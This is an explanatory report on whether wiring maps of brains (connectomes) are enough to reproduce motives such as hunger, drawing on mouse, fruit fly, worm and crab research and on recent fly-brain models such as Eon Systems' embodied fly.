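Mice need dopamine to keep eating normally. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, a review, describes mice that Zhou and Palmiter bred without an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, but they gradually eat and move less, and they die at about three weeks old. L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, can save them. They eat normally and survive even if dopamine in the striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, is restored to only a tenth of its normal level.

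*Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* notes that these mice still strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. The usual interpretation is that they like food but do not want it enough to eat.

*Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017) complicates this interpretation. Even three days after their last dose of L-DOPA, the mice started eating about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they ate less. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. The mice also had trouble with hard pellets, so clumsy eating may explain part of the starvation.

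Bacharach and colleagues found a similar split in mice with normal dopamine. When they silenced the dopamine neurons each time a mouse approached food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less. Dopamine may therefore matter more for starting and continuing a meal than for approaching food, at least in these conditions. On any of these interpretations, a dose of L-DOPA can get a mouse to eat when it would otherwise starve, and it does this by supplying a chemical rather than new connections.

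### Hunger in a fruit fly

A fruit fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Hungry flies do this more readily. *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor* (2026) reports that flies did so after 12 hours without food, and that their taste neurons also responded more strongly to sugar.

Dopamine is part of the reason. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes a dopamine neuron that becomes more active the longer a fly goes without food. Its branches spread through the area where the sugar-sensing neurons end, and a dopamine receptor on those neurons makes them respond more strongly. Silencing this neuron makes starved flies less likely to extend the proboscis to sugar, and making it more excitable makes even fed flies more likely to do so. This circuit is close to a real version of the imaginary sugar neuron.

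The change in the taste neurons is sometimes hard to detect. In *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* (2019), starvation did not significantly raise the peak response to sugar, though the total response over time did rise at one concentration. Hunger also acts further along the pathway. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) activated the neurons at each stage in fed and starved flies, and found that hunger affects the sensory neurons and two of the neurons that receive their signals. A model that adjusted only the taste neurons for hunger, even by the right amount, would therefore still underestimate a starving fly's appetite.

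*The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly* describes a different chain of events through which hunger changes smell. In a starving fly, insulin signalling falls, and some smell neurons respond by making more receptors for a chemical called short neuropeptide F. According to *Endocrine cybernetics* (2022), these neurons release the same neuropeptide themselves, so the extra receptors amplify their own output. Their connections stay the same, but they release more transmitter at their synapses, and the fly becomes more attracted to food smells such as vinegar.

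Root and colleagues found that these extra receptors were necessary and sufficient for the stronger response to vinegar. But they do not explain all of hunger's effects on smell. *The CCHamide 1 receptor modulates sensory perception and olfactory behavior* (2013) found that starved flies responded more strongly to every odour tested, including a repellent and several odours that flies detect mainly through neurons without this neuropeptide. *Satiation state-dependent dopaminergic control of foraging in Drosophila* (2018) reported that hungry flies that could not smell still found food, helped by taste and probably by sight and moisture.

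Hunger also controls whether a fly acts on what it has learned. When the fly is well fed, a group of dopamine neurons suppresses the output of the mushroom body, a brain structure that stores associations between smells and food. Hunger makes those neurons less active, and the fly can then follow a smell it has learned to associate with food. Dopamine increases the response to sugar in one part of the fly's brain and suppresses a learned response to food smells in another. Builders of an emulation would need to know where dopamine acts and on which receptors, as well as how much of it there is.

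### Where the ingredients reside

The table sorts these ingredients by where they come from. The categories overlap because hormones from the body act on receptors in the brain, and learning can change both the connections between neurons and the chemistry that sets how strong those connections are.

| Ingredient | Where it resides | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Connections from AgRP neurons to other brain areas | Wiring | Let hunger affect eating and the reward system |
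| Fibres from dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens | Wiring | Link encounters with food to the effort to eat it |
| Pathway from the fly's taste neurons to its proboscis | Wiring | Turns the taste of sugar into feeding |
| Learned associations between food and a place, flavour or smell | Wiring and chemistry inside the brain | Direct the animal towards what has fed it before |
| NPY in the mouse | Chemistry inside the brain | Prolongs appetite and increases the dopamine response to food |
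| Dopamine | Chemistry inside the brain | Sustains eating in mice and adjusts taste and memory in flies |
| Receptors for short neuropeptide F in the fly | Chemistry inside the brain | Strengthen signals from smell neurons during starvation |
| Ghrelin and leptin | Body | Raise or lower AgRP activity as energy stores change |
| Nutrients from a meal | Body | Keep AgRP activity low after the animal has eaten |
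| Water balance of the blood | Body | Activates thirst neurons when the animal is short of water |
| Sugar and hormones in the fly's blood | Body | Set off the changes in taste, smell and memory |

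## What a map of the wiring leaves out

Only three of the eleven ingredients in the table above are purely wiring, and a fourth, learned association, is partly wiring. A connectome does not record the rest. A wiring-only model could still want the right things if the connections allowed only one kind of behaviour, whatever parameter values its builders chose for everything else. Research on crabs, worms and flies suggests that the same connections usually allow a range of behaviours.

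### What a connectome records

A connectome shows each neuron's shape and position as well as its connections. People sometimes confuse this kind of map with those made by the Human Connectome Project, which used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to map large-scale pathways in living people's brains. MRI can show bundles of fibres running between regions, but not individual synapses.

*Sequencing the Connectome* separates these two scales. A regional map shows, for example, that the retina connects to the visual thalamus, which connects to the visual cortex. Such a map is enough only for a level-two model in Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation.

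Even a map of every synapse leaves out much of what determines behaviour. The table lists the main omissions, most of which also appear in *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review centred on the fruit fly.

| Missing or uncertain | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Two connections with the same number of synapses can have very different effects |
| Receptor types | The same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another |
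| Ion channels | They affect whether a neuron fires steadily, in bursts or not at all |
| Neuromodulators | They strengthen, weaken or silence connections |
| Hormones | They link the brain's activity to the state of the body |
| Glia | They adjust synapses and help to form and remove them |
| Rules of learning | They determine how connections change with experience |
| Electrical connections, in many maps | They pass current directly from cell to cell and are hard to see under an electron microscope |

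In a simple model, the effect *w* of one neuron on another is the product of four numbers:

*w = s × n × q × m*

Here *s* is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, *n* is the number of synapses, *q* is their average strength, and *m* is the gain that neuromodulators set at that moment. A connectome supplies *n*. Suppose neuron A excites a cell through 20 synapses with a strength of 0.1 each, and neuron B excites it through two synapses with a strength of 3 each. If *m* is 1, A's effect is 2 and B's is 6, although someone with only the map would expect A's effect to be ten times B's.

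The worm *C. elegans* speeds up when something touches its tail. The touch-sensing neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. By killing selected neurons with a laser, researchers found that only one of those classes was essential to the response. That class shares just two chemical synapses and two electrical connections with the touch sensors. For a touch to the head, the key link consists of two connections out of 58.

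### One circuit, several behaviours

About 27 neurons produce the rhythms that move a crab's stomach. One rhythm runs all the time and another comes and goes, and some neurons switch between the two. Neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse in this circuit and, depending on which are present, can start or stop a rhythm, change its speed, or silence a connection that looks intact under a microscope.

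Even a circuit of two neurons can behave very differently with the same wiring. In one experiment, researchers linked two crab neurons that do not normally connect, using a computer that imitated inhibitory synapses. Each neuron then inhibited the other, so they fired in turn. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of one ion current in the cells greatly changed how long each cycle took.

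In the worm *C. elegans*, the same wiring can support opposite responses to a chemical. A sensory neuron called ADL responds to a pheromone that other worms release. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its electrical connections encourage the worm to gather with others. A receptor for neuropeptides can suppress the electrical route. The connectome contains both routes, so it cannot show whether a particular worm will approach the pheromone or avoid it.

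### Many settings, the same behaviour

Circuits with widely different synaptic strengths and neuron properties can also produce almost indistinguishable activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, where they varied these strengths and properties across more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab's continuous stomach rhythm.

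This could make an emulation easier to build, because some values may not have to be exact. But it also makes a model harder to check, since a correct rhythm does not show that the values behind it are correct. Two models might match under test conditions and then diverge when a neuromodulator arrives or the animal warms up. In that case, at least one of them would be a simulation rather than an emulation, in the terms used earlier.

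A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, started with 100 models that had different settings but similar output, then changed the settings to see how well each model kept its rhythm. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for models built only from wiring, because the number of synapses gives a rough idea of a connection's strength, but a connectome contains nothing comparable for ion channels.

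### Measured signals in the worm

Researchers have had a connectome of *C. elegans* since the 1980s, so they can use the worm to test directly how well wiring predicts activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to a pulse of light and glowed when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and recorded which others responded over the next 30 seconds. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

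Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6 per cent, had a reliable functional connection, meaning that activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second. Pairs directly connected in the wiring diagram were more likely to pass this test, but a large share of these pairs passed a separate test for having no functional connection.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues could not simply compare responses with synapse counts. They modeled how signals would travel along every path. They took each connection's weight from the connectome, estimated from gene activity whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and used common assumptions about timing.

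Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more, but overall its predictions had larger errors than guessing the average response for every pair. Randi and colleagues scored the predictions with *R²*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing the average, and the score was below 0.

The strengths and signs in the model might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues adjusted them to fit the measured responses as well as possible, without adding any connections missing from the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor.

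Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides and other neuromodulators that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells it does not touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, and the signals matched the wiring somewhat better than in worms without the defect.

A neuron called RID shows the effect most clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. In normal worms, all three responded strongly, and all three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second.

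The measurements also predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms, and did so better than the model based on wiring.

The experiment has limits. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain crawls much more slowly than ordinary worms even when free. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions in their model could explain some of the mismatch. They also suggest that signaling by drifting neuropeptides may suit a tiny animal particularly well and might be slower or weaker in a mammal's larger brain. But slow signals still matter for wants, as NPY's long-lasting effect on a mouse's appetite shows.

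### A second map, of neuropeptides

If neuropeptides carry signals that the connectome misses, researchers could try to map those signals too. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues drafted such a map in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023). They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second has a matching receptor, and their fibres run close enough for the chemical to pass between them.

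Even on a cautious assumption about how far neuropeptides travel, the resulting network contains about 34 per cent of all possible connections, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both kinds of connection, which is about 5 per cent of the pairs that neuropeptides link. One pair of neurons, known as CAN, has no chemical synapses but many neuropeptide connections in both directions.

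This map shows where signals could pass. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred it from gene activity and from laboratory tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors, without measuring the signals themselves. Like a wiring diagram, the map is also static. It can show that a neuron could respond to a neuropeptide linked to hunger, but not how much of that neuropeptide is present when the worm is hungry.

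### Where wiring does predict function

Wiring has been a better guide in parts of the fruit fly's brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the neurons that detect motion. The researchers took the connections from the connectome, then set the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the model to detect visual motion, with the methods used to train artificial neural networks. The model's predictions about individual neurons agreed with measurements from 26 studies. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in real brains generally do.

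In this case, the connectome and a known task together were enough to make good predictions. The builders knew that the circuit detects motion, so they could train the model to detect it. To do the same for motives, they would have to know what a person wants and train the model to want it. The model might then behave like the person in familiar situations, but it would be a faithful emulation only if the training also happened to reproduce the internal causes of the person's behaviour.

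Flies also have an internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge*, researchers modelled part of this system and found that its connections could produce such a patch. They still had to choose the synapse strengths. To see how much those choices mattered, they simulated 10,000 versions with randomly altered strengths and sorted the results into groups.

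Researchers also had to check the wiring of the compass region against neural activity. Most earlier models treated two neurons as connected if their branches overlapped in microscope images. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) tested 70 pairs of cell types by activating one type with light and recording from the other.

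Wiring alone has sometimes suggested what a circuit does. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a class of fly visual neurons called Dm3, which researchers divided into three subtypes with the help of the connectome. A researcher predicted from the subtypes' connections that they help the fly see shapes and edges. Recordings from living flies later supported the prediction.

Another example involves motivation. Two types of neuron in the fly's brain appear to act as a toggle switch for information about fly-sized objects. The connectome showed that this switch connects to neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that a fly's internal state would affect it. They then used light to make flies aggressive and found that the aggressive behaviour depended on the switch. The connectome correctly showed where the circuits for aggression and vision connect, but it could not show how aggressive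 the mapped fly had been.

### How much recording would help

If a connectome is not enough, builders could add recordings of the living brain. Recording from every neuron would be extremely difficult in a large animal, so the number of neurons they would need to record matters.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. The "teacher" network stands for the real brain. The "student" network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, as a model built from a connectome would. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's activity.

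Identical connections were often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, letting the student predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons too. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, rather than on the size of the network, according to an abstract of *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025). The fly's compass, which Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used as a test, should be an easy case because the activity of its many neurons mostly follows one quantity, the direction the fly is facing.

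This is one of the more encouraging results for emulation, since a large brain might not need proportionally more recordings. But nobody knows how many independent patterns underlie a person's motives.

The timing of the recordings would also matter. The imaginary sugar neuron is silent in a fed insect whether its gain is 1 or 1.5, so builders could not tell the two values apart from a recording made after a meal, or learn from it that the gain rises to 2 when the insect is starving. To give a model the right appetite, they would have to record the animal both hungry and full, and do the same for fear, fatigue and every other internal state they hoped to reproduce.

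### Did anyone expect wiring to be enough?

Supporters of emulation can object that they already know this, as the economist Robin Hanson does in reply to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that hopes for emulation may be misplaced. He points out that some properties below the level of the connectome clearly affect the mind. Testosterone, for instance, influences a wide range of behaviour. The more such details matter, he argues, the further away emulation must be.

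In his blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson agrees but finds the point unsurprising. He writes that every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years considers how much detail inside the neurons a copy would need, and that nearly everyone expected the pattern of connections not to be enough.

Participants in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report mostly favoured levels of detail that include more than connections, which supports Hanson's account. So the evidence from worms and crabs counts against treating a model built from a connectome as a faithful emulation, but it does not refute the idea of faithful emulation.

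A former student of Mandelbaum's replied under the post that Hanson had misread the paper. According to the student, Mandelbaum is arguing about a copy of the connectome alone, which might not even behave like the original. The student cites Mandelbaum's question of whether such a copy could still be you if it were a sickly sloth while you were bursting with energy. The hunger experiments make such a difference plausible, because the same connections can produce eager or indifferent behaviour depending on the chemicals present. Mandelbaum also argues separately that motivation may require feeling, and that argument does not depend on how much a connectome leaves out.

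### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists about whether the structure of a preserved brain holds its memories. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some molecules. These answers are compatible because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors, which are molecules. Someone who believes that memories lie in synaptic strengths can still doubt that a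 connectome records those memories.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions by a method that fixes the tissue chemically and stores it in the cold. The method stops all activity, but researchers expect it to keep proteins and other molecules in place, so the preserved brain would contain far more information than a connectome. The participants gave these median estimates:

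| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation from it, using recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
| Could they do so if they also had recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

Participants disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. On the first question, answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so relatively few participants gave an answer near the median. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30 per cent against 50, but the difference was not statistically significant.

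The rise from 40 to 62 per cent fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that recordings can supply information that structure alone does not. Participants' median estimates of when emulation would have an even chance of success were around 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

These figures are expert opinion on a question nobody can yet test, and some participants described their answers as speculation. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, so the respondents may not represent their fields.

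The survey's questions about emulation also concerned behaviour that depends on long-term memory, and none of its questions covered motives. If the builders of an emulation got the synapses right but the chemistry of hunger wrong, it could remember meals its original had enjoyed but never want to eat.

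## What the worm, fly and mouse models do so far

Despite these gaps, researchers have built working models of whole nervous systems, and in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Some of the models walk, groom themselves or feed. Hunger in a real animal is a standard for judging whether any of them has a motive. It persists when no food is present, makes the animal look for food, and fades after a meal.

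### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* was an obvious place to start because its nervous system is small and was mapped long ago. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described an international open-science project to simulate the whole animal. Its software combines electrical models of neurons with a simulation of the worm's soft body. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, explains how the team joined its nervous-system model, c302, to its body model, Sibernetic. The project was meant as a tool for biologists, who could remove parts of the simulated worm and watch how its behaviour changed.

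In 2024, Zhao, Wang and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which simulates the worm's brain, body and surroundings together. Its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. The review *From small brains to smart machines* describes a model of this kind that reproduces the shapes of the neurons, their connections, the muscles and the mechanics of a soft body.

This zigzag is the nearest thing to a motive in the worm models. The simulated worm senses the chemical, corrects its course and ends up closer to the source, so someone who defines wanting purely as a disposition to act might say it wants to get there. But a real worm can approach or avoid the same chemical depending on its neuropeptides, as the pheromone example showed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models in general still largely omit neuromodulation. They also describe proposals to activate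 the worm's neurons systematically and measure how each responds to its inputs. These measurements would replace many of the guesses in current models.

### How the fly model works

Most of the fly projects of 2026 build on the Berkeley model mentioned earlier as an example of something close to wiring-only. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it as follows:

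1. They took 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain.
2. They made every neuron an identical leaky integrate-and-fire cell, which rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV.
3. They labelled each neuron excitatory or inhibitory, using software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from microscope images.
4. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 mV.
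5. They made selected neurons fire at a chosen average rate and simulated one second of activity, repeating each experiment 30 times.

Let *u* be a neuron's voltage above rest and *g* the input it is receiving, both in millivolts. Between spikes, the model follows two equations:

*T du/dt = g − u*, *τ dg/dt = −g*

The voltage moves towards *g* with a time constant *T* of 20 ms, while *g* fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 ms. Each incoming spike adds *w* to *g*, where *w = s × n × 0.275 mV*. As before, *s* is +1 or −1 and *n* is the number of synapses.

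Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike adds 27.5 mV to *g*, but *g* fades so quickly that the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV. The voltage must rise by 7 mV to reach the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire. Two spikes 5 ms apart would raise it by more than 8 mV and make the neuron fire.

This model uses constants for the last two terms of the earlier formula for a connection's effect, *w = s × n × q × m*. The average synaptic strength *q* is 0.275 mV everywhere, and the gain *m*, which neuromodulators control in a living brain, is always 1.

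The value 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, during feeding. The researchers therefore built in the model's response to sugar at that firing rate, but they did not choose which neurons would carry the signal.

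The wiring determines which neurons respond. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations. With the correct strengths, they activated it in every simulation.

This model comes close to meeting the five conditions for a minimal brain emulation. It has spiking point neurons, a synapse-level connectome and about 91 per cent of the fly brain's 140,000 neurons. It arguably fails the condition on cell types, because its neurons are all alike except that some are excitatory and others inhibitory.

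### What the accuracy figures measure

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent agreed. Most of the predictions were about whether activating or silencing a particular type of neuron would affect feeding or grooming.

The largest set came from a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's main feeding area. The researchers activated each type with light and watched whether the fly extended its rostrum:

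| The model's prediction | Rostrum extended | Not extended |
|---|---|---|
| Would extend | 10 | 1 |
| Would not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types had no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false positive. Shiu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84 per cent without this screen.

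Press coverage of the company's fly often gave a different figure. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, and the website Human Progress gives the same number. It may come from the screen, since it is not the overall accuracy in the original paper. Both figures cover only a few reflexes, which the researchers chose because biologists already knew a good deal about them, so neither means that the model reproduces over 90 per cent of what a fly does.

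Within that range, the model made at least one surprising prediction. Taste neurons labelled Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, activating them made MN9 fire less. Shiu and colleagues also activated these neurons in living flies. As the model had predicted, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar solution but still extended it to strong solution.

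Some of the fly model's failures involve chemistry. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies, but the model predicted that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. They disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, but only in those cells, and this impaired feeding as silencing the cells had.

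### Sugar without hunger

The fly model responds to sugar whether or not a real fly would be hungry. Shiu and colleagues list internal state and long-range neuropeptides among the things it leaves out.

In the model, the user sets how fast the sugar-sensing neurons fire, from 10 to 200 times a second. A user could choose a high rate to imitate a starving fly or a low rate to imitate a fed one. The model includes the pathway that hunger normally adjusts, but nothing inside the model changes the firing rate.

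The model contains the fly's dopamine neurons, but it treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory transmitters. A spike from a dopamine neuron pushes the receiving cell a little closer to firing, without changing how strongly the cell responds to its other inputs. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model handles such neurons less well.

Every neuron in the model also has a baseline firing rate of zero, so the whole brain is silent until someone activates a neuron. The model's only changing quantities are *u* and *g*, which fade within tens of milliseconds unless input from other neurons sustains them. A starving fly in an empty jar searches for food, but the model has no lasting shortage that could start a search.

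A builder could add a hunger state to the fly model. In its simplest form, this would be a number for the fly's energy reserves that falls over several hours and rises when the fly feeds. If low reserves made the sugar pathway respond more strongly, the model would feed when its reserves were low and stop after a meal. For the model to search for food, the number would also have to affect walking. Such a state would begin to look like a want in the broad sense used here, because it would move the model to bring something about. It would be a faithful emulation of the fly's hunger only if it reproduced the changes in insulin, dopamine and receptors that cause the behaviour in the fly.

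### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, gave this model a virtual body. In March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of the virtual fly following taste cues towards slices of banana. The fly stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats.

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), who runs the company, called the result "a real uploaded animal". He said it had 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" from just four ingredients: the connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. His announcement describes no separate test of the fly with its body, and 91 per cent is what the 2024 model scored without a body.

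Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly works and was much more cautious. The team combined three existing models: the 2024 brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' model of motion vision, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 ms, the software passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain model and from the brain model to the body.

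The brain model doesn't control the legs directly. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team reads the activity of a few of them and uses it to steer controllers that produce the actual movements:

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What the builders or the body model supply |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Activity in the neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | Leg movements from a controller trained to imitate walking flies |
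| Walking forward | Activity in the neuron oDN1 | Leg movements from the same kind of controller |
| Cleaning the antennae | Activity in the antennal descending neurons | "Virtual dust" that activates touch neurons, and the cleaning movements |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9 | The link from food contact to taste neurons, and the proboscis movement |
| Seeing | Visual activity fed in from the separate vision model | Very little, as vision hardly affects behaviour yet |

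Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The team set by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the senses and how strongly each descending neuron affects the body, and says it made such choices "somewhat arbitrarily".

Taste signals make the fly in the video approach food and feed, and simulated dust activates a grooming circuit. The fly seems to want a meal and to want to be clean first, but the design requires neither want. According to Eon Systems, "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing". Nothing in the published design would make the fly respond less to banana after a large meal, so it resembles the sugar neuron with its gain fixed at 2.

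Critics objected to the word "uploaded" more than to the engineering. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon needed more than a video to support such a claim, and asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that, at the time of the announcement, the company had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and criteria for success.

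Shiu accepts part of the criticism. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says it is fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The realistic walking in Eon's video is weak evidence that the fly's brain has been copied, because a trained controller can produce walking from almost any brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made this point by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly.

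The researchers took the *C. elegans* connectome, which has 302 neurons, and set the strengths of its connections from the numbers of synapses. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs copied recordings of real flies walking.

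The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the worm's connections never changed during training. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately while getting the biology wrong. In this report's terms, their model simulates a fly's walking without emulating the fly or the worm.

*eLife* published the study in August 2026 with three reviews. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the main claim solid but wanted more analysis. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, and one reviewer asked them to show this by testing random or shuffled connections. Another pointed out that worms move by bending rhythmically, so the connectome might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. The remaining reviewer raised the same possibility and doubted that the approach would work as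 well for behaviours such as navigating by sight. That reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not built it to be meaningless.

Shuffling a model's connections is a good way to test whether its wiring produces a behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the wiring was not responsible. The 2024 fly model passes this test for feeding, since shuffling almost always abolished the response to sugar. No comparable result is available for the body in Eon's video. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might walk. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection applies in either case.

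In Eon's fly, the connectome helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or feeds, and trained controllers determine how it moves its legs. These two parts need to be judged separately. Motives explain why an animal starts or stops doing something, so they belong with the connectome's part, and a more graceful walk would not be evidence that the model wants to get somewhere.

### The male fly and the video games

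A map published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 removed one of Eon's difficulties. The connectome Eon used for its fly covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. The new map, from Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), covers both in a male fly and identifies 166,691 neurons. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026).

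The map still has gaps. Berg and colleagues' software detected about 312 million contacts between neurons, but only 40.1 per cent of them link two neurons that a person has checked. That is why Januszewski and Jain give a figure of 125 million connections.

Comparing this map with earlier female ones also shows how wiring can contribute to motives. Berg and colleagues found 262 types of neuron that occur only in males and 69 that occur only in females. The male types include the P1 neurons, which promote both courtship song and aggression. A female connectome would lack these cells, so a model built from it could not produce male courtship through the same causes, whatever its chemistry. A model would also need more than these cells, because a male does not court all the time and experience changes how he courts.

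Within days of the release, programmers were connecting the map to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports versions that played *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) lists others that parked a car, traded Bitcoin or played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* version said that it was overtrained on one song and made little use of visual input. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or changed its connection strengths through training.

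A high score in such a game is little evidence of what a fly wants. Training adjusts the system until it does better at a goal the programmer chose, and the same procedure could train the same connectome to lose.

At least one hobby project does feed a model's movements back to it as sensory input. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a model of all 166,700 neurons. A webcam provides its vision, and its motor neurons set the speed of a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine send signals about its movements to the neurons that handle balance and leg position, so the model's behaviour depends partly on what it has just done, as an animal's does. But it uses the fixed settings of Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which include no hunger.

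### Public unease

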